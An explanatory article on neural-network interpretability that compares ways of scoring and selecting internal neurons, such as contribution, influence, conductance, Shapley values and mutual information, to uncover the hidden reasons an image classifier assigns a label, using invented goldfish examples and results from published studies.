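# Finding the hidden reasons behind a neural network's label by selecting internal neurons

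## What counts as a reason for a label?

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, without explaining how it arrived at that label. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, gives the label "goldfish" both to a photo of one goldfish and to a photo of a shoal. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) used that pair to ask whether the same process produced both labels. The processes could differ, since the network might rely on one large orange body with a fan-shaped tail in the first photo and on scattered small orange shapes in the second.

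Researchers look for latent reasons, which are hidden features, or combinations of features, that lead the network to a label on some or all of the inputs that receive it. These reasons matter in practice because a network can label its test images correctly for reasons that will fail on other inputs, and the labels alone don't reveal this. Most of the methods were first developed for image classifiers, but the same question applies to language models that label text.

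### Inside the goldfish classifier

A network of this kind is a stack of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, and each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. A neuron is a unit in a layer that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. In image networks, a layer usually applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, which produces a grid of numbers called a channel. "Neuron" then often means the entire channel, averaged over the picture, but usage varies. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, uses the word for the elements of such grids as well as for the units of ordinary layers.

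The last layer of neurons before the output is the penultimate layer. For each label, the network multiplies every activation in that layer by a weight, a number that training has set, and adds up the products. The sum is the label's logit, its raw score. The network then turns the logits into probabilities, and the label with the highest one wins. With activations a and weights w, and a constant b for the label:

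logit = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

A neuron's contribution to the label is its weight multiplied by its activation. ResNet-50, another common classifier, has 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer, but three are enough for an example. The figures below are invented, and b is set to zero.

| Neuron responds to | Weight to "goldfish" | Activation, one fish | Activation, shoal | Contribution, one fish | Contribution, shoal |
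|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange scales | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| one large fish outline | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| many small bodies | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit | | | | 7 | 7 |

Both photos reach a logit of 7. The orange-scales neuron makes the largest contribution to each, so it explains much of the label but none of the difference between the photos. That difference comes from the other two neurons.

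Attribution means dividing an output among the pixels or neurons that produced it. At the penultimate layer, this is the arithmetic in the table. A neuron in an earlier layer affects the output through several more layers, so attribution methods have to estimate its effect, often from the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes a little. Räuker and colleagues warn that such an estimate is valid only where a linear approximation of the network is valid, and that it cannot directly provide a causal explanation.

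Ablation comes closer to one, because it intervenes. The researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average, and lets the rest of the network run. Zeroing the many-small-bodies neuron takes the shoal's logit from 7 to 4 and leaves the lone fish at 7. (In a real network the effect of ablating one neuron can depend on which others the researcher has also altered, as Räuker and colleagues point out.)

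Clustering groups inputs that have similar lists of numbers. A clustering program given the activations from a few hundred goldfish photos might well separate photos of single fish from photos of shoals, even though it wasn't programmed to count fish.

The names and numbers in the table are invented. A real neuron has an index but no description. It may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

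### Three things that go by the name of "reason"

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) works through a standard example in which a network sorts photos of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Suppose someone asks why the network labeled a certain photo "waterbird". One answer is "because photos of waterbirds mostly have water in them", which describes a pattern in the data. Another is "because a neuron that responds to water raised the logit", which describes a feature inside the network that changes its output. A third is "because the bird has webbed feet", which justifies the label. People give all three as reasons, often together, and each can be true without the other two.

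A pattern in the data can match the label perfectly, as when every waterbird photo carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photo does. The network may still not use the signature, perhaps because someone shrank the photos before training and blurred it away. A signature also doesn't justify calling anything a waterbird.

Suppose a network trained on ordinary photos has come to depend on the background, and is then run on a new collection in which half the birds of each kind stand in front of water. In that collection, water is no longer correlated with either label, and a pond behind a pheasant doesn't justify calling it a waterbird. Ablating the water neuron would still change the network's outputs, so the feature is present inside the network without a matching correlation in the data.

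A feature can also justify a label without appearing in the data. If every bird in the collection is afloat with its feet underwater, webbed feet would still be a good reason to call one a waterbird, but the pictures contain no such pattern for the network to learn.

Steinmann and colleagues use separate terms for the first two. A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. It becomes a shortcut only when a network bases its output on it. An audit of the photos can find many spurious correlations without showing that any of them became a shortcut.

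The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes a related distinction for human action, between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and the reasons for which someone in fact acts. In its example, the fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity counts in favour of the tax, but a corrupt finance minister may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. A network has no motives, so the comparison is limited, but in both cases what produced an outcome can differ from what would justify it, even when the outcome is correct.

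Selecting neurons is a way to look for features inside the network, but people still have to judge whether those features justify the label.

### Core and spurious features

The usual terms for that judgement come from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A core feature is always part of the object the label names. A spurious feature is likely to occur with the object but isn't part of it, such as the fingers in photos of a "band aid". In the goldfish photos, a tail fin would be core and a glass bowl spurious.

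Singla and Feizi found that a standard ResNet-50 labelled their photos of a drake (a male duck) correctly 95.4% of the time, but relied mostly on spurious features outside the bird, such as the water. Adding mild noise to regions with these features reduced accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding it to core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6%.

Finding that two labels have different latent reasons does not show that either reason is bad. The many small bodies in the photo of the shoal are all goldfish, so most people would presumably count that feature as core, and they would presumably say the same of the single large outline.

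Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the aim were to classify birds by their habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few of a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers used a causal definition. Across the literature, researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it would not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it was harmful.

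One of their examples is a network that learned to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by using a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. One could object to the token on any of the four grounds. Water behind a duck is a harder case, because it would be quite a reliable cue in most new photos, and people probably use it themselves when the bird is far away. So whether a cue is "spurious" depends on what the network is for, but one can measure how much the network relies on the water without settling that question.

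### One picture and a whole dataset

The most familiar explanation of a label is a heat map, which colours the regions of one picture by how much each contributed to the output. For the lone goldfish, it would probably highlight the fish. This helps explain one photo but does little to answer the question about all the goldfish photos.

A heat map shows which part of an image matters, but not what about that part matters. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe this as having the "where" without the "what". If the map highlights a fish, the network could be responding to its colour, scales or outline. Singla and Feizi show a photo of a cougar behind wires in which one neuron's heat map covers both. They could tell that the neuron responded to the wires only after they altered the photo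 to increase the neuron's activation.

A single heat map also gives the viewer nothing to compare it with. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) discusses a "flamingo" label that rests on feathers, red colour and water. One photo can't show whether that is the usual mixture for flamingos or has too much water in it. Going through the heat maps one by one invites the viewer's own bias. It is also slow, because ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of these experiments, has about 1,300 training photos per label.

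Averaging heat maps over many images can help when the images are framed alike. The researchers who found the metal token did this with chest X-rays, which all have much the same framing. Goldfish appear anywhere in the frame, so an average of their heat maps would be too blurred to show what the network responded to.

An explanation of a label should cover the whole dataset, and it may have to list several reasons. For the label "lemon", Fel and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the photos. The rest depended mainly on a wedge shape, a pile of round yellow objects, or green objects hanging from a tree. A single ranking for the whole label would put peel first, which is wrong for one photo in ten. It would also hide differences in how reliable the reasons are. When the pile of yellow objects mattered most, the network labelled only 40% of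 the photos correctly. The list also helped explain mistakes. The network labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel, and a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape.

### The steps that the methods share

Methods that look for such a list differ a great deal in their mathematics and rather little in their outline.

1. Collect the inputs to which the network gave the label.
2. Score the neurons in some layer for their part in the label.
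3. Select a few neurons with high scores.
4. Group the inputs by how those neurons behave on them.
5. Name what the neurons respond to, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most.
6. Test whether the network's output changes when one disturbs the neuron or the feature.

Every method has to collect the inputs that the network gives a label, whether or not the label is correct. A researcher who collected only real lemons would miss the orange and the cathedral that the network also labels "lemon."

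Any of the other steps may drop out. Singla and Feizi took the photos that their network gave a label, averaged each neuron's activation over them, multiplied the average by the neuron's weight to that label, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons of the 2,048. Crowd workers then looked at five photos per neuron and judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. The noise experiment on drakes was the test. They did not group the photos, so the result is a set of features for each label and no division of its photos by reason. (The neurons came from a network specially trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs, which tends to make neurons easier to read. The noise test could then run on any other network.)

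Dreyer and colleagues compute a relevance score for every neuron in a layer instead of selecting some of them. A neuron's score is the share of the logit that a backward pass through the network assigns to it. They then group the inputs by their full lists of scores and present a typical input from each group. *Spectral relevance analysis*, which *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes, clusters heat maps instead of scoring neurons, and treats each cluster as one prediction strategy. Fel and colleagues keep most of the neuron-selection procedure but replace single neurons with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons treated as one unit.

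Naming a reason is unnecessary if the aim is only to flag unusual inputs, since their distance from the typical case can be measured without describing it in words. Skipping the test of whether a reason affects the label is riskier. Fel and colleagues point out that "grass" may be important for describing a network's activations on a photo of a St Bernard but not crucial to the label "St Bernard". Clustering those activations could produce a group of dogs on lawns, which a person would name correctly without knowing whether the grass affected the label. Finding that out requires removing the grass and checking whether the label changes.

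## Which neurons push the network towards a label?

At the penultimate layer this question has an exact answer, because the neurons' contributions and the constant b add up to the label's logit with no remainder. To get from one photo to a whole dataset, one averages the logit over every input to which the network gave the label. The weights stay the same from input to input, so only the activations need averaging:

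average logit = b + w₁ × mean(a₁) + w₂ × mean(a₂) + w₃ × mean(a₃) + …

A neuron's contribution score for the label is its term in this sum. Singla and Feizi used this score to pick their five neurons for each label.

The figures below are again invented, and b is zero for both labels. The activations are averages over photos that the network labelled "goldfish".

| Neuron responds to | Mean activation | Weight to "goldfish" | Contribution to "goldfish" | Weight to "clownfish" | Contribution to "clownfish" | Difference |
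|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange scales | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| fan-shaped tail | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| green water | 3.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Average logit | | | 2.2 | | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The green-water neuron is the most active, but its weight is negative, so it counts against "goldfish". The tail neuron is the least active and contributes the most. Ranking by activation would therefore reverse the correct order of these three neurons. Ranking by weight orders them correctly, but it would also put a neuron with a weight of 10 first even if that neuron never responded to goldfish photos.

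Early work often used only one of the two factors in the product. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (*Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, 2017) compared six ways to rank neurons in a network trained to detect people. One added up a neuron's activations, one added up its weights, and one measured the correlation between the neuron's activation and the network's output across 50 slightly noisy copies of the same image. They then found the image patches that the top neurons responded to. For every ranking, between 91% and 96% of the top patches showed part of a person. The test used five images, so it can't show which ranking is best.

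### Pushing towards one label or away from another

The network outputs the label with the highest logit, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the label. The orange-scales neuron adds 1.0 to both "goldfish" and "clownfish", so it doesn't help distinguish them. The logit for "goldfish" is 1.1 higher than the logit for "clownfish", and the tail neuron contributes slightly more than that to the difference.

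With more than two labels, one can subtract a neuron's average contribution across all labels from its contribution to each. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) do this in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* because a neuron that contributes equally to every label in effect contributes to none. Whether to subtract, and what to subtract, depends on the question. Orange scales might explain very well why the network preferred "goldfish" to "tench", a greenish fish, but they don't explain why it preferred "goldfish" to "clownfish", which is also orange.

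The split also depends on the choice of zero point, which here is an activation of zero. If the orange-scales neuron output 2.0 on every photo in the collection, its contribution of 1.0 would act like part of the constant b. To find what is special about goldfish photos, one can first subtract the neuron's average activation over the whole collection.

A more important problem here is that averaging over a label hides how a neuron's activation varies between photos. The tail neuron's mean of 0.5 could come from an activation of 0.5 on every photo, or from an activation of 5 on one photo in ten and zero on the rest. Its score is 1.5 in both cases, even though in the second it contributes 15 on a tenth of the photos and nothing on the others, which looks like a separate latent reason.

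### Influence in earlier layers

A neuron in an earlier layer has no single weight connecting it to the label, and later layers may amplify its activation on one photo and suppress it on another. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) use a gradient to measure such a neuron's effect in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, after making three choices.

The slice is the place where the researcher cuts the network in two. The part before the cut, h, turns an input x into a list of activations z, and the part after it, g, turns those activations into an output. The quantity of interest is the number to explain, such as the network's score for "sports car", or its score for "sports car" minus its score for "convertible". The distribution of interest, P, is the collection of inputs to explain. It can be one photo, all the photos of sports cars or the whole dataset. Influence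 is then an averaged gradient:

influence of neuron j = average over inputs x from P of ∂g/∂zⱼ, taken at z = h(x)

Neuron j's influence is how fast the quantity of interest would change if the neuron's activation rose a little, averaged over the inputs.

Changing the quantity of interest can change which neurons have the most influence. In VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, Leino and colleagues looked for the middle-layer channels that most influenced the "sports car" score for one photo. The top two responded to the wheel and the side of the car. When they instead used the difference between the "sports car" and "convertible" scores, the top channel responded to the hard roof, which is how most people would tell the two apart.

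The formula follows from a few axioms. If the output is a weighted sum, a neuron's influence must equal its weight. Influence may depend only on how the network behaves on inputs from the chosen distribution. The influence for a mixture of two distributions must be the average of their separate influences, weighted in the same proportions. Leino and colleagues prove that only the averaged gradient satisfies these axioms for a network's inputs, and they use two more axioms to extend the proof to internal neurons.

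Because of the first axiom, a penultimate-layer neuron's influence on a logit equals its weight for that logit. In the table, the influence would be 0.5 for orange scales, 3.0 for the tail and −0.1 for green water, regardless of what the photos show. So influence and contribution differ even where both are easy to compute. Influence describes how the logit would change if the activation changed, while contribution divides up the logit that the network produced.

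Averaging can also cancel out a neuron's effects. A neuron whose gradient is 2 on half of the photos and −2 on the other half has an influence of zero, although it matters on every photo.

### Cutting a one-label classifier out of VGG16

If a few neurons really carry a label, a network reduced to those neurons should still recognise it. Leino and colleagues tested this on five randomly chosen ImageNet labels, at a layer of VGG16 with 4,096 neurons. For each label they computed every neuron's influence on the label's probability, averaged over photos of that label. They kept a number of neurons with the most positive influence and a number with the most negative, set all the others in the layer to zero, and let the rest of the network run. If the reduced network output the label, that counted as "yes", and any other output counted as "no". (Keeping neurons with negative influence makes sense,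 since a classifier that only has evidence for chainsaws would presumably find chainsaws everywhere.)

For comparison, they built the same kind of classifier from the neurons with the highest average activation. The table gives each version's recall, the share of a label's photos that it recognised.

| Label | Whole network | Neurons chosen by influence | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
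| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

The best classifiers kept less than a quarter of the neurons. Leino and colleagues report that a classifier needed only 1% of the layer, or about 41 neurons, to match the whole network's performance. Classifiers with neurons chosen by activation needed at least half of the layer to do as well, and with close to 1% they recognised no photos.

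These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of how many positive and negative neurons to keep, and reported the one with the best recall. They don't mention checking that choice on a separate set of photos. Recall should also rise simply because zeroing three-quarters of the layer removes much of the support for the other 999 labels. The jump from .14 to .71 therefore doesn't mean that the original network had a hidden ability to recognise most chainsaws.

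Precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, was 1.0 for every classifier in the table. This may not answer the objection, because the whole network also scored 1.0 on all five labels, which is surprisingly high for a thousand-label classifier. Perhaps the test contained few photos that anyone could mistake for these objects.

The gap between influence and activation is harder to explain away, because the activation-based classifiers had the same advantages and still did worse on all five labels. Leino and colleagues didn't try activation multiplied by gradient, so the experiment is evidence against ranking neurons by activation alone but leaves open how influence compares with contribution.

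They also switched off neurons in order of influence and measured how fast the label's score fell. It fell almost as fast with one ranking for the whole label as with a new ranking for each photo. A ranking of pixels did not carry over from one photo to another like this. For those labels, at least, many of the neurons that mattered for one photo seem to have mattered for the others too.

### Activations as evidence

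In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) start from the philosophical idea of a reason for belief instead of from calculus. A reason in this sense is something that raises the probability of a claim, as dark clouds do for rain. They treat each neuron's activation as evidence about the input.

Take a set of inputs and write down a neuron's activation on each. That list is the neuron's reasons vector, r. Now imagine someone who knows that the network has received one of these inputs but not which. Before looking at the neuron, this person gives input k a probability b(k), usually the same for all. The neuron then shifts belief towards the inputs on which it is most active:

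new probability of input k = b(k) × exp(r(k)) / sum over all inputs m of b(m) × exp(r(m))

Comparing the odds of a label before and after the update shows how strongly the neuron pushes the network towards that label. The odds are the probability of the inputs with the label divided by the probability of the rest.

strength = ½ × ln(odds after / odds before)

Suppose there are four inputs, of which the first two carry the label, and the neuron's activations are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Each input starts with a probability of ¼, so the odds of the label are 1. The update multiplies the first two probabilities by exp(2), about 7.39, and the last two by 1. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the probabilities are roughly 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06. The odds are now about 7.39. Their natural logarithm is 2, and the strength is half of that, or 1.

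Activations of 0, 0, 2 and 2 would give −1, so the neuron would count as evidence against the label. Activations of 2 on all four inputs would give 0, since a neuron that is always equally active is not evidence for or against the label. The exponential also favours neurons that respond rarely but strongly. With activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the average over the labelled inputs is still 2, but the strength rises to about 1.66. A neuron that responds strongly to one kind of goldfish photo could therefore outrank one that responds moderately to all of them.

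Computing reason strength only requires running the network forwards, without gradients. However, the formula doesn't include the weights leading out of the neuron. If those weights were all set to zero, a neuron with strength 1 would keep that strength even though it no longer affected the network's output. Reason strength therefore measures what a neuron's activation indicates about the label, and finding out whether the network uses that information requires an intervention.

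Hornischer and Leitgeb carried out such interventions on LeNet, a small network they trained to read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. They computed strengths from 1,024 test images and altered 20 of the 128 neurons in a hidden layer.

To push the network away from a digit, the researchers gave it images of that digit and altered the 20 neurons whose activations were the strongest evidence against it. They set each neuron's activation to m − 3a, where a was its current activation and m was its mean. For every digit except 1, the network changed its answer every time.

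Pushing the network towards a particular digit is harder, because only one of the ten answers counts as a success. The first experiment used images of other digits and set each of the 20 neurons that gave the strongest evidence for the target to m − 5a. The network then gave the target digit about 60% of the time, except when the target was 3, 4 or 9. A second experiment used a LeNet trained with an extra objective that rewarded its output neurons for giving strong evidence for the right digits, and the success rate rose to between 60% and 80% for all ten digits.

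Getting a chosen digit 60% of the time is decent evidence that the strengths pick out neurons that the network uses. But the interventions are violent. A neuron with a mean of 1 and a current activation of −2 goes to 11 under the second formula, which may be well beyond anything it outputs on a real image. Twenty neurons are also nearly a sixth of the layer, and Hornischer and Leitgeb report no comparison with 20 neurons chosen at random. For the push away from a digit, where any other answer counts as a success, that comparison could have made a real difference. (How to choose replacement values is a problem for every kind of ablation.)

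Three LeNet networks trained from different random starting points recognised digits equally well, but the neurons that pushed them towards the label "3" differed from one network to the next. A list of selected neurons therefore can't be carried over to another trained copy of the same design.

### One network, two sets of scores

A simple argument distinguishes these scores for neurons that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant multiplies its activation by the same constant on every input. Dividing its outgoing weights by that constant then keeps the next layer's input the same as before. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this property to construct infinitely many sets of weights that compute the same function.

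The network hasn't changed in any way that an input could reveal, so a measure of what pushes it towards a label should arguably not change either. Contribution passes the test, because the constant cancels:

(c × activation) × (weight / c) = activation × weight

The other scores don't pass. Suppose the orange-scales neuron, which has a mean activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5, has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 on the four inputs of the earlier example. The middle column below shows the results when c is 0.1.

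| Score of the orange-scales neuron | Original | Activation × 0.1, outgoing weight ÷ 0.1 | Each of two identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Raw gradient | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Reason strength | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contribution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The network still gives every photo the same logits as before, but the neuron's rank among the three neurons in the fish example changes. It falls from second to last by activation and rises from second to first by gradient, ahead of the tail neuron, whose gradient is 3.0.

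In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) ran a version of this test on pruning, which means removing neurons to make a network smaller. One common method keeps the neurons whose activations vary the most. Asiaee rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100, without changing the network's function, and compared the sets of neurons the method kept. Their overlap fell to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the overlap of about a third expected from choosing neurons at random. A score that multiplies the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights kept the same neurons every time.

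It is less clear how much this matters for an ordinary trained network. Nobody scales neurons up by a factor of 100 before studying them, and training may well leave the neurons in a layer on roughly similar scales. That would help explain why influence worked as well as it did on VGG16. The axioms behind influence don't rule out the problem, since a rescaled neuron counts as a different neuron under them. If influence is supposed to depend on the units, as a price per kilogram differs from a price per gram, then a ranking by influence compares neurons that each have their own unit.

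Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation would stop influence and reason strength from depending on the activations' scale. Lengerich and colleagues' correlation score doesn't need this step, because rescaling the activations doesn't change their correlation with other quantities.

Contribution has the weakness that it falls when a neuron is split into copies, as the last column of the table shows. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several other changes that leave a network's function intact, including duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Each copy of the orange-scales neuron then contributes 0.5 instead of 1.0, although its mean activation and reason strength stay the same. If training has spread one feature over ten similar neurons, each may score too low to make the top five, even though together they dominate the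 logit.

### Neurons that depend on one another

One way to extend contribution to earlier layers is to multiply a neuron's activation by its gradient instead of its weight. The constant still cancels, and the result at the penultimate layer is the same. But a gradient describes only the effect of a small change around the current activation.

Suppose an output equals the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either activation doesn't affect the output, and both gradients are zero. Ablating either neuron alone has no effect either, because the other keeps the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to zero. Any score that measures one neuron at a time, with everything else in place, therefore misses both.

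Conductance deals with this by following the network up from a neutral starting point. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, begin with a baseline input, such as a black image, and brighten it gradually until it becomes the photo. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the resulting formula amounts to a simple sum:

conductance = sum over the steps of (gradient at that step) × (change in activation during that step)

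In the example, both activations rise together from 0 to 1. The output rises only until each activation reaches 0.5, so each neuron has a conductance of 0.5. A layer's conductances always add up to the output for the photo minus the output for the baseline. If the rest of the network is a plain weighted sum, a neuron's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation, which is its contribution measured from the baseline.

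Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on an Inception network. For each of 100 photos, they ablated the top ten channels one at a time and measured how closely each score tracked the resulting drop in the logit. The correlation was 0.07 for activation, 0.49 for influence, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They point out that ablating one channel at a time is close to measuring a gradient, so the test favours gradient times activation. When they removed channels together in order of conductance, an average of 3.7 were enough to change the label. Removing the top ten by influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photos.

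Another of their experiments comes closer to showing what matters for a label across many photos. For each of four sets of five labels, they averaged each score over 30 photos per label, selected a few top channels, and trained a simple classifier on those channels alone to tell the five labels apart.

| Channels selected by | Accuracy with 5 channels | Accuracy with 20 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 47% | 60% |
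| Influence | 49% | 73% |
| Gradient × activation | 57% | 84% |
| Conductance | 69% | 88% |

Activation again came last, and the two scores that combine activation with gradient did best. The test set had only 20 photos per label, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. In a small digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues found that conductance, which follows the whole path, predicted the effect of ablations about as well as a single gradient times the change in activation. They warn against expecting this elsewhere.

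Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can even have the wrong sign. A neuron with a weight of +1 and an activation of −1 lowers the output by 1, but its influence is +1. In a network that rated the sentiment of film reviews, influence had a correlation of −0.43 with the effect of ablation. Leino and colleagues reply that a measure of sensitivity need not add up to the output, and that the two kinds of score measure different things. They also question the path, because half-darkened photos are unlike anything in the dataset and the network's behaviour on them may be irrelevant. Both replies seem fair, but a share of the logit is the more direct answer to why a set of photos received a label.

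*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) considers every combination of neurons instead of following a path. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The method starts with every channel fixed at its average output, then switches the channels back on one at a time, in random order. A channel's Shapley value is the improvement from switching it on, averaged over all possible orders. In the two-neuron example, whichever neuron comes on first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 0.5.

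Inception-v3 has 17,216 channels, and each one doubles the number of combinations. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders for switching channels off instead of testing every combination. They stop measuring an order once so many channels are off that the network no longer works, and they focus the remaining measurements on channels that might still belong among the top 100. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) also uses this kind of approximation.

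Removing the 10 channels with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels made no difference. To find channels that matter for one label, Ghorbani and Zou scored each channel by its contribution to recall on that label and left out the channels that mattered most for overall accuracy. For "carousel", removing the top 20 channels by Shapley value reduced accuracy on the label to 8%, while removing the top 20 by conductance reduced it to 40%.

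These values relate to a slightly different question from the one about logits. Recall counts only real carousels, so a channel's value doesn't include its effect on whether the network labels a bandstand "carousel". Counting every photo that receives the label could fix this, since the method works with any measure of performance.

Each channel also has only a single value for each label. For "dumbbell", one of the critical channels responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with their arms visible. Both belong on the list, but the list doesn't show whether the network used them on the same photos.

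## Which neurons separate different reasons for the same label?

Suppose that the "goldfish" logit depends on two neurons, A and B:

logit = A + 0.5B

Neuron A responds to orange and outputs 3 on every photo that gets the label. Neuron B responds to many small bodies, so it outputs 1 for a shoal and 0 for a single fish. The logit is 3.5 for a shoal and 3 for a single fish. The two kinds of photo are equally common, so A's mean contribution is 3 and B's is 0.25. A ranking by contribution therefore puts A first. But A's activation is the same on every photo, so only B's activation distinguishes shoals from single fish.

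Selecting neurons for what they reveal about the kind of photo instead keeps B and drops A, even though A is the reason all the photos share. Zeroing A would reduce the logits to 0.5 for the shoal and 0 for the single fish, so every photo would probably lose its label. Zeroing B would only reduce the shoal's logit from 3.5 to 3 and leave the single fish's logit unchanged. A full account of the label needs both neurons, but neither ranking selects both.

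### Paths that keep the label

Early work on this problem looked for the few neurons that are enough to keep the label. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the best-known version, the critical data-routing paths that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018. They multiply each channel's output by a non-negative number called a gate. For each photo separately, they adjust the gates until most are close to zero but the network still makes the same prediction. The channels whose gates stay positive make up that photo's critical path. One could then compare the paths of different photos.

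A path can preserve the prediction but omit the reason for it. In the three-neuron example at the start of the report, the shoal's logit of 7 came from orange scales (4) and many small bodies (3). Setting the scales neuron's gate to 1.75 and the bodies neuron's gate to zero also gives 7. The resulting path is shorter, but it contains only the neuron that shoals share with single fish.

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) objects more generally to pruning, because the paths it finds do not necessarily encode the critical information about the input. Pruning here means selecting the smallest group of neurons that leaves the network's response unchanged. The paper proposes selecting neurons by their contribution instead. Vu and colleagues object to the gated network itself, which they regard as a second model distilled from the first, with no guarantee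 that its paths are faithful to the original.

However, selecting neurons by contribution would select neuron A again. *NPC* (2022) defines an input's critical decision path as the neurons with the largest positive relevance in each layer, and a parameter sets how many to keep. Neurons like A would be on the path of every goldfish image. *Neural Response Interpretation* also cites an earlier finding that the pathways of active neurons overlap significantly for inputs of the same class, as one would expect if such neurons dominate. Such paths may be better at distinguishing goldfish from tench than at separating goldfish images that get the label for different reasons.

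They can still be useful within a label, since an input that takes an unusual path stands out. *PathFinder* (2022) extracts typical decision paths from trained networks and uses them to find such outliers. One of its networks read handwritten digits as a sequence of pen positions. The digits 2, 3 and 7 passed through some of the same clusters of activations, presumably because all three can start with a similar stroke.

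### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information puts a number on what B has and A lacks. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If C is the kind of photo and p(c) is the share of photos of kind c, the entropy of C is:

H(C) = − sum over kinds c of p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Two equally common kinds give an entropy of 1 bit, the amount of uncertainty that the answer to one fair yes-or-no question removes. The mutual information between C and a neuron's activation Z is the uncertainty that goes away when one learns the activation:

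I(Z; C) = H(C) − H(C given Z)

Knowing B leaves no uncertainty, so B carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the full bit of uncertainty remains after knowing it. If B were wrong on one photo in ten of each kind, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, and B would carry about 0.53 bits.

The bits carried by separate neurons don't always add up. A perfect copy of B would also carry 1 bit, but B and its copy together would still carry only 1. A pair can also carry more than the sum of its neurons' bits. Suppose two neurons each switch on for half of the photos, independently of each other, and a photo shows a shoal exactly when one is on and the other is off. Either neuron alone carries no information about the label, but the pair carries the full bit. A search for the most informative set therefore has to consider combinations, and a layer of 2,048 neurons has 2²⁰⁴⁸ of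 them.

Mutual information also depends on the collection of photos. If we add photos of tench on which A outputs zero, A becomes highly informative about whether the label is "goldfish" or "tench", but it still gives no information about shoals.

### From a hidden reason to a set of neurons

NeuCEPT tries to find neurons like B when nobody knows the kinds in advance. Vu and colleagues model the reason as a hidden variable C, which takes one of a few values and determines how the network generates the label. For goldfish photos, C might be 0 or 1. Each value should produce its own pattern of activations. The goal is to select neurons whose activations remove most of the uncertainty about C, ideally without redundancy.

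Nobody can compute a neuron's information about C directly, because C is hidden. Vu and colleagues work backwards from the output instead. In the penultimate layer, they want the neurons that hold the most information about the label's logit. In the layer before that, they want the neurons that hold the most information about the ones just selected, and so on towards the input. If S(l) is the set selected in layer l, the objective is:

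S(l) = the set S in layer l that maximises I(activations of S; activations of S(l+1))

The method limits the complexity of the set because adding a neuron never lowers mutual information. Without a limit, the whole layer would always be one of the best answers. The calculation uses only inputs from the class under study, which is why the method doesn't select a neuron like A.

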